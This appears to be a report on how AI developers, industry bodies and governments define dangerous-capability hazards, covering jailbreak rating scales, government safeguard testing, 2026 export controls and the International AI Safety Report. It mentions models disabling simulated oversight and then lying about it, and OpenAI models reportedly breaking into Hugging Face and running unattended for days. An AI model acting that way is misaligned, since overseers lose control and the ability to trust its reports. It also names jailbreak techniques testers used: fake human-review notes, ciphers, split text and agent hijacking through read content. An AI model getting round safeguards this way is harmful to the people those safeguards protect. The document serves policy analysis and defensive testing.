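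| OpenAI | Mostly the model itself | Automate operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws; at the top level, do so against many hardened critical systems, or devise new attacks |

The members agree most on the discovery of new software flaws. Five of the six mention it, and the Forum itself notes that nearly every company treats it as an important marker. Only Microsoft's wording clearly refers to people with little skill, and only Meta and OpenAI clearly describe a model carrying out an attack from start to finish. The heading "cyber" can also cover different harms. Meta has a threshold for fraud under that heading, while Anthropic, in a 2026 account of its Claude Fable 5 model, put ordinary fraud and scams outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, the systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

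The Forum acknowledges some of these gaps. It says companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or a well-defended target. It also says frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most damage.

The report offers a common vocabulary for tests, defining exercises, simulated networks and trials that compare people with and without AI. Companies have been slower to adopt the same tests. The Forum's partial list has nine public benchmarks, only two of which were cited by more than one member. One, SWE-bench Verified, measures general software engineering. The other, Cybench, is a set of hacking challenges. Meserole told Congress a few months later that Anthropic's Mythos had solved every task in it. Cybench can therefore no longer show which of the strongest models is more dangerous.

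### Rating failures of safeguards

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum moved from describing its members' thresholds to proposing a measure of its own. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a way to grade jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Without a common scale, two companies could describe the same jailbreak very differently, or spend time fixing a minor problem while a serious one remained.

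An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each scale:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No advantage over existing tools and models | About as much ability as the model has without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without redesign |
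| Ease of deployment | Highly knowledgeable people must steer the model | A novice can run a largely automated operation with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or specialized equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores for capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing new is not serious just because it is easy to find, though companies should still handle it through their usual security procedures.

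The baseline for capability gain moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrated the same principle in its own earlier draft scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero on capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. A moving baseline makes sense when a security team has to decide what to fix first. But a fall in the number of critical ratings would not show that attackers had become less capable, because the tools available to all of them might have improved.

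The Forum's scale closely resembles Anthropic's July 2026 draft, which Anthropic developed with industry partners. The draft also uses four scores, for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Tom's Hardware noted the likeness but could not confirm that one led to the other. The draft probably had some influence, since Anthropic helped found the Forum and publicly thanked the member companies' security experts for their work on the new framework. Amazon and Google DeepMind also said they had contributed.

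This scale is the Forum's most direct attempt at harmonizing, but it applies to failures of safeguards and adds no hazard to any member's list. It is also unfinished, as the Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do not, the ratings will make companies' claims look comparable when they are not. Representatives of five members praised the scale in the announcement. Meta was not among them, though that alone does not mean it objects.

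### Does the Forum fix the boundary of concern?

Critics could reasonably object that companies should not define, through a body they fund, which dangers deserve their strictest promises. The companies have an interest in a short list, because each hazard they track brings tests, safeguards and possible delays. The Forum adds to this worry by calling the overlap between its members' lists a consensus and then organizing experts around it. Readers who see the same three domains in report after report might take them for a scientific finding about which risks are worst.

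The Forum could also influence governments, even without asking for a particular law. Meserole said that the Forum does not lobby and that he wanted to inform public debate. The Forum has testified to Congress and sent comments to the US government's standards and AI safety bodies, and officials who adopt its definitions would also adopt its choice of subjects.

The Forum's defenders can point out that somebody has to write definitions, and that the companies know things about their models that outsiders do not. If one company calls its model safe compared with 2021 and another compared with last month, the public cannot tell which model is more dangerous. A shared baseline would help critics as much as companies, because critics could show that a company had failed a standard it had accepted. Shared definitions might also make it harder for a company to quietly weaken its own.

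This is a strong case for the Forum's work on measurement, but that work has had limited benefits so far. Members can agree that help to a novice is dangerous but disagree about how much help is too much and what baseline to measure it against. Until they settle those questions, outsiders have to study each framework separately.

Critics have a stronger case that the Forum steers its members' attention than that it controls their risk lists. It has not prevented Google DeepMind from tracking manipulation or Meta from including fraud, and it took up nuclear security although some members had no threshold for it. But it has provided money, workshops and access to six companies at once for only a narrow set of dangers, so specialists in other fields must persuade each company separately.

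The Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies should not decide alone how much risk society should bear, and says that weighing AI's benefits against its dangers requires public discussion and input from many kinds of people. So far, it has requested comment on narrower questions. In its 2025 report, it asked readers to help refine and harmonize how companies carry out their frameworks. Experts can comment on the jailbreak ratings until December 21, 2026, and the Forum will then review their suggestions with its members. A commenter could argue for rating jailbreaks that enable mass manipulation, but the Forum has asked only about cyberattacks.

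## What have government AI institutes led developers to test?

Government AI institutes, unlike the Frontier Model Forum, do not depend on AI companies for funding. They can also consult people with secret knowledge of weapons and hacking. Britain opened the first one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The United States followed with its own AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

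Neither institute was set up to decide which models a company may release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system safe and will not take responsibility for release decisions. The UK institute tests models with the developers' agreement.

### From an agreement to a published result

Joint testing begins with a voluntary agreement between an institute and a developer. The American institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the summer of 2024. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that it also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to both companies. In May 2026 the institute, now called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According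 to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. A new government can therefore change the purpose of the testing even if no company changes its framework.

Next, the developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. CAISI frequently receives versions with weakened safeguards or none. To test the safeguards themselves, an institute needs more than the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving UK AISI unreleased safeguards, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep testing.

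The institute then tests the model with sets of questions that have known answers, and with tasks that the model attempts as an agent, using software tools in a simulated environment. A scientist may watch the model work and probe its weak points, and a red team tries to make it answer malicious requests. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also describes planned studies of uplift.

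The developer hears the results privately and decides what to change. Results can come often during long projects. For example, OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open at critical times.

The public learns the least about government testing, which developers usually mention in a model's system card, sometimes very briefly. In June 2024, Anthropic reported that the British institute had tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its American counterpart. The institutes can also publish results, but they may withhold some. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased.

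### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes published their first joint tests, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in November and December 2024. Both models are now long out of date, but the reports show what governments chose to test when they first had the chance.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards. Both institutes compared each model with similar ones already available. The table gives the results they published as percentages, with the best comparison model in brackets.

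| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving AI models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model performed much better than its rivals, though o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. The institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

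The scores also depended on how the institutes ran the tests. In the Sonnet report, no model scored above 36% on the British hacking tasks. A month later, one of the same four models scored 46% when it was tested for comparison with o1, on what appears to be the same set of tasks. The institute had presumably found a better way to run the model. The version of o1 the institutes received had trouble using software tools, and they had to adapt their own programs to help it recover from errors. A better version might have scored higher. A company that used one such score to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold could easily be wrong.

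On its own, Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the American institute's biology questions. When the institute gave it access to specialized software for analyzing biological data, its scores rose, at times above those of the experts. An attacker could use such software too, so testing the model alone may underestimate the danger. The British institute withheld its biology results for both models.

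The companies' frameworks already covered most of these subjects, so the institutes gave the developers a second measurement of dangers they had already named.

### Finding holes in safeguards

The tests of Sonnet's safeguards had a clearer result. The American institute got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and the British institute, which added jailbreaks of its own, could do so routinely. Both did much more of this work over the next year, and it has produced the best evidence that the institutes change what developers do.

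In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's experts found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent through the material it reads, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had previously worked with CAISI mainly on what its models could do, and called this project a first step into testing the security of agents.

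UK AISI spent that summer attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of forbidden requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, and others to new training for OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI also began to test its monitoring system against a set of universal jailbreaks the institute had discovered, which is the clearest case of an institute's work leading to a new test at a developer.

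Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers got around early versions of the company's classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised requests with ciphers or broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of only blocking that attack.

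These are mostly the companies' own accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic published them on the same day, and the institutes promptly welcomed them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* called the collaboration successful, and NIST credited CAISI's research with concrete improvements. Everyone involved had a reason to present the work favorably. But the companies admitted to specific failures, so the claim that outsiders found those failures is fairly believable.

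The institutes' work changed safeguards and tests, but the companies still defined the hazards. UK AISI looked for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". Anthropic said the institutes had helped it see where its threat models might need more evidence, but it didn't say which models or whether it had changed any. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic credited an institute with a new threshold.

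### How much depends on secret knowledge?

The founding document of Britain's AI institute argued that only governments can run national security tests, because they require "very sensitive knowledge". If so, companies can't buy these tests from a consultancy. Specialists from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, helped with the cyber part of the o1 test, as did the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. CAISI's newer agreements allow testing in classified settings.

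The argument is most convincing for nuclear weapons, because a company may not know which facts are secret, and officials who do may not be allowed to tell it. Anthropic began working on this in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear stockpile. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Such a tool lets a company use some of the government's judgment without learning the secrets behind it. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

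The NNSA contributed a safeguard related to nuclear weapons, but it did not put them on Anthropic's list, since the company's first policy already covered them. Anthropic later limited its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons despite the agency's help, since a company can keep a safeguard for a danger after removing its threshold.

Secret knowledge explains much less of the work on jailbreaks, because testers don't need a security clearance to try a cipher or a false note about human review. OpenAI attributed CAISI's success with ChatGPT Agent to a combination of skills in machine learning and traditional hacking. The testers also had months of generous access and direct contact with the engineers. A private evaluator under the same conditions might have found many of the same flaws. It is harder to tell in biology, because the British institute has kept such results private.

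### What changed when the institutes were renamed

Critics of the institutes worry more about which hazards they look for than about their expertise. Britain's first plan was broad, with four priorities: misuse by malicious people, harm to society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Harm to society included bias, discrimination, invasions of privacy, psychological effects and damage to democracy. The UK AI Safety Institute later appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on these harms.

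The American institute had a narrower plan from the beginning. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes a mission covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. But a month later, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the institute's director, Kelly (2024), listed an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security.

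Both governments then moved further toward security. The table compares their stated priorities before and after the renaming.

| Topic | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack | Kept | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of control | Kept, with tests of autonomous behavior and funding for research | Tested AI development in 2024; loss of control not named in 2025 |
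| Manipulation | Kept, as "human influence" | Named in 2025 only as foreign influence through rivals' AI systems |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Individual rights in the 2024 mission but not in the 2025 statement |
| Other crime | Added a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named |
| Rival countries' AI | Not named | Added, including hidden "backdoors" in foreign models |

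The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's founding plan does not fully support these claims of continuity, because it included bias among the things to test for.

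The institute kept some of its work on society after the renaming, though its new name might suggest a focus only on weapons and hacking. Its first public review of two years of testing covered human influence as well as cyberattack, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior and safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

In Washington, the change was partly about opposing regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticized the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. It gave CAISI the added duties of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules on American technology and assessing how the United States compared with its competitors. An evaluator with these duties may find it harder to tell an American company that its list of hazards is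 too short. However, the statement introduced its examples of dangers with "such as", so CAISI remained free to test for others.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, told The Independent that a range of harms might now go unaddressed (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the new partnership between the British government's AI institute and a defense laboratory. It thought the government was moving toward using AI in defense, although the models have security weaknesses.

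A government could reasonably divide the work this way. Courts and equality regulators can investigate a biased hiring tool after people complain about it, but a government can't wait for complaints about a biological weapon, and few public bodies know how to test for that risk. The division is reasonable only if somebody takes on the other harms, and Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

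There is little evidence that the institutes made the companies' lists narrower. Anthropic's first framework, published before the British institute opened, already focused on catastrophic misuse and dangerous autonomy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made bias a tracked hazard during the fifteen months when it was an official British priority. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework two months after the institute changed its name, but the institute kept studying how models influence people, so the renaming probably didn't cause the removal.

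The institutes probably affect how companies spend their effort more than which hazards they list. An engineer who gets a report from UK AISI about a weakness in the biological safeguards has an urgent task, a way to check the fix, and a government team that will test the safeguards again the next week. Staff who work on discrimination have no comparable partner. A company could therefore become much better at managing the hazards that security agencies also work on, without changing its list.

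### The June 2026 restrictions

Until 2026, a company that disagreed with a government tester could release its model anyway. That became less certain in the United States in June of that year, soon after Anthropic showed that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, instructs several agencies to develop secret benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

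An earlier draft of the executive order asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The final order states that it does not authorize compulsory licenses for AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives August 1 as the deadline for the benchmarks.

The order gives government a more direct role in defining a hazard than the institutes had, because security officials set the threshold and judge whether a model has reached it. But the order covers only cyberattack, which the leading developers already tracked. The benchmarks are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. Developers will see the assessments only "as appropriate".

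Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model that it had released on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners in cyber defense. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and explains that the requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

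Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not released the letter at the time. Most of what is known about the reasons for it therefore comes from the two sides. They agree that it began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Techzine reported that the prompt was simply "fix this code".

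The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much the jailbreak mattered. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described a workaround that opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same material to weaker models, several of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

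Anthropic chose the models, ran the comparison, and stood to gain a great deal from the result. But its claim is specific enough for a rival to check, because the list includes models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. The government has offered less public evidence for its view. It may have had secret evidence, since Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns. The disagreement is partly about which tools to compare a model with.

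Anthropic trained a new classifier and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers.

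This episode shows that a government can get a company to strengthen a safeguard within weeks. The government acted on a warning from another company and used a trade rule, without referring to any threshold in Anthropic's framework. The executive order did not prevent this because, although it declined to create a licensing system for AI, it left the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports unchanged.

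Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. It described Washington's approach to new models as ad hoc. Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the officials' tests. Anthropic also began drafting the jailbreak scale that the Frontier Model Forum's rating framework later resembled.

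Those promises applied to models that advance capabilities "relevant to national security". A developer that keeps these promises has good reason to prepare its cyber and weapons tests well before a release, but no similar reason to prepare other tests.

The British institute has no comparable power. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that this had worried British officials. A year earlier, Anthropic had publicly praised the institute for finding weaknesses that the company had missed.

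## How does the International AI Safety Report's list compare with the developers'?

Besides testing models, UK AISI helps run the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The report sets no tests or thresholds, but it covers several hazards for which the leading developers have no threshold. People nominated by governments on every inhabited continent advised on the report.

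### How the report is made

Countries at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, asked for the report. The British government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, chairs the report.

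More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February 2026. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The full draft then went to senior scientific advisers, about 30 civil society groups, 18 companies and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of the panel, which gave technical advice but did not endorse any policy. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio took final responsibility.

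The 29 countries include China but not the United States, so the government with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no nominee on the panel.

All three companies reviewed the draft, as did Meta and Microsoft. They could point out mistakes or argue about emphasis, but could not remove a passage. People from other channels of influence also took part. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote SaferAI's study of the frameworks, led a chapter. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research was one of the writers, and Jasper Götting, who helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, was an informal reviewer.

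### The eight hazards

The 2026 edition has eight sections on hazards. The first four cover malicious use, the next two cover malfunctions, and the last two cover "systemic risks". Here that term means harms from the widespread use of AI across society, which differs from its meaning in EU law.

| Heading in the 2026 edition | An example of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Listeners took AI copies of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time, but nobody has reliable totals for the harm |
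| Influence and manipulation | Talking to an AI system shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking to a person |
| Cyberattacks | In a competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software |
| Biological and chemical risks | A biological AI model designed a significantly altered virus, though one that infects only bacteria |
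| Reliability challenges | In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions |
| Loss of control | In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it |
| Labour market impacts | Studies found no effect on total employment, but fewer young workers in the most exposed jobs |
| Risks to human autonomy | After several months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at finding tumors without it |

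The International AI Safety Report uses evidence up to December 2025, and some of it is now out of date. The report describes no known cyberattack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish, and it says that agents at the time could not operate alone for long. Seven months after the evidence cutoff, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and reportedly worked on their own for days. Even this incident did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people cannot regain control or can do so only at extreme cost.

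### What changed between editions

The first edition, from January 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the second edition kept only "emerging risks", which arise from AI's most advanced abilities. Bengio thought careful analysis was most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and he wanted to complement a new UN scientific panel on AI. That panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its subjects, listed in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), include human rights, the environment, the economy and child safety. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

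The narrower scope brought the list closer to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of which has a threshold for any of the four subjects that the report dropped. Nothing in Bengio's explanation suggests that companies asked for the change. However, NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks cover unlawful discrimination, which the international report now leaves to others.

The team also published two interim updates in late 2025, because it thought the field was moving too fast for an annual report. According to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first discussed new evidence on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the difficulty of overseeing advanced models. All three subjects already appeared in the developers' frameworks. The second update covered safeguards and the frameworks themselves, and found that the number of companies with a framework had more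 than doubled in 2025.

### The lists side by side

The table below compares the eight headings with three leading developers' frameworks as of late 2025: OpenAI's version 2, Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. "None listed" means the framework had no threshold for the hazard, though the company may still have studied it or had product rules about it.

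| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Influence and manipulation | Product safety | None listed | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Under assessment | Threshold |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Reliability | None listed | None listed | None listed |
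| Loss of control | Threshold for self-improvement; research on long-range autonomy and self-replication | Threshold for automated AI research | Thresholds for automated AI research and for misalignment |
| Labor market | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Human autonomy | None listed; some research on users' emotional attachment | None listed | None listed |

Google DeepMind had thresholds for at least part of four of the eight hazards, OpenAI for three and Anthropic for two. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which have no section in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. All three companies gave automated AI research its own heading, while the report discusses it as a possible future capability and as something that could hasten loss of control.

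Four of the hazards had no threshold at any of the three companies. Developers deal with two of them, crime and unreliable answers, at least partly through ordinary product safety. For example, they often close accounts they find to be involved in crime, and they train models to make fewer factual errors.

Cohere's framework does include such harms. It covers child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code, and rates each by its likelihood and severity in the setting where a customer uses the model. But a framework can list many harms without being rigorous, and Cohere tied for last place on risk identification in SaferAI's study.

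### Lost jobs

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, are highly exposed to AI, meaning that they include tasks AI could do or help with. An exposed job will not necessarily disappear. Suppose AI lets a translation agency do twice as much work with the same staff. The agency can keep everyone if lower prices bring in enough new customers, but it may dismiss half its translators if demand stays the same.

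Which tasks AI takes over also matters. Automating the expert parts of a job tends to open the job to more people at lower pay. Automating the parts that beginners do tends to raise pay and reduce the number of jobs.

The early evidence is mixed. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment. Other studies found that young people's employment had fallen in the most exposed occupations, while older workers' employment in the same occupations held steady or grew. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, but demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose.

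All this makes it hard to write a capability threshold for job losses. A developer would need a test that predicts the harm. It could use a model's score on office tasks to estimate which occupations the model will affect, but not whether employers will dismiss people, retrain them or hire more. Job losses also might not meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since governments can support people who lose their jobs. That support may not work well, because studies of retraining have had mixed results.

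A developer could still make other commitments, such as slowing the release of AI systems so that workers have time to adapt, which some researchers have proposed. Researchers have little data on how much each occupation actually uses AI, so they often rely on estimates of exposure. Developers can see some of this use in their own records and could promise to publish the data regularly.

### Weaker human autonomy

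Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a person's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. AI could weaken autonomy in several ways. For example, people may lose skills that they stop practicing, as the clinicians who looked for tumors apparently did. Their case is a small, early example of the slow decline that the Frontier Model Forum's criteria would probably exclude.

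People may also accept an AI system's answer without checking it. In an experiment, 2,784 participants labeled data using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is easier for a developer to study, because it happens inside the developer's own product. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% show signs consistent with psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about 1 million and 490,000 people, respectively. The figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. People who already have mental health problems tend to use chatbots more. Some studies of "companion" chatbots have found more loneliness, some less, and some no measurable effect on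 social health.

Leaving out emotional dependence is harder to justify than leaving out job losses. A capability threshold would fit badly here too, because dependence is affected by how the product works and how people use it, as well as by what the model can do. But a company could set a limit on something it already measures, such as the share of users who show signs of dependence, and promise to change the product if the share rose above that limit.

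OpenAI could answer that its framework covers only severe harm. The International AI Safety Report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, let alone harm on the scale the framework requires. Still, if hundreds of thousands of vulnerable people use a product every week, OpenAI should at least explain publicly why it thinks such harm is unlikely.

### Has the report changed any framework?

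OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Meta and Anthropic for particular ideas but does not link any of its changes to the report. The report's 2026 edition came too late to have caused the additions it describes, such as the sections on harmful manipulation and misalignment that developers wrote in 2025. The first edition came out early enough to have contributed, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

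The developers' influence on the International AI Safety Report is much easier to find than the report's influence on them. Much of its evidence that criminals and governments use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security reports. Its section on biological weapons draws on the precautions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took with new models in 2025. When the International AI Safety Report treats a danger as pressing, it may be partly because developers had already done so.

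### Should developers have to explain what they leave out?

The report is for governments but makes no policy recommendations. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview from the report's launch, Bengio said that the slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers."

Governments' nominees commented on the science, but the governments did not agree to the list, and the published text does not necessarily represent the views of those that supported it. Listing a hazard also doesn't make AI developers responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues treat the question of who is best placed to reduce each risk as unsettled, and employers and labor ministries can probably do more about lost jobs than OpenAI can. Holding companies responsible for every entry would also give those that review the draft a strong reason to argue for a shorter list.

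But requiring developers to explain why they don't track a hazard would burden them much less than requiring them to track it. Anthropic could state in a paragraph why it has no threshold for job losses and what it does about them instead. SaferAI's study found that few companies now give such reasons. If they had to work from somebody else's list, they could not explain only the omissions that are easy to defend. The leading developers have also reviewed the International AI Safety Report's list, so they can hardly object that it is unfamiliar.

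This seems the better argument, as long as nobody treats the list as complete. The list has no section on the use of AI to build monopolies or to keep politicians in power, for example, although Bengio told Transformer that these dangers get less attention than they deserve. The report can't compel explanations, so the duty to explain would have to come from a company's own promise or from a government. The EU has gone further with its own list, which companies that sign its Code of Practice must use when they assess their models.

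## How did consultation shape the EU's list of systemic risks?

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Under Article 55, the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines systemic risk only in general terms and relies on a code of practice to help identify the specific risks.

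Signing the Code is voluntary. It is the default way to show compliance, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI. Companies that do not sign have had the same legal duties as signatories since 2 August 2025, but must find another way to show that they meet them.

These duties apply to few companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Code's drafters assumed that the duties would affect 5 to 15 companies.

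### A consultation with about 1,000 participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for these rules, chose independent experts to write the Code. They led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Matthias Samwald chaired the risk assessment group, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led the technical safeguards group.

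The experts had received nearly 430 written submissions when they presented the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that November. They received 354 responses to that draft and 336 to the next. The organizers wrote on the feedback form, reproduced in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), that the final Code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible". Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, four weeks over Christmas for the second and less than three weeks for the third.

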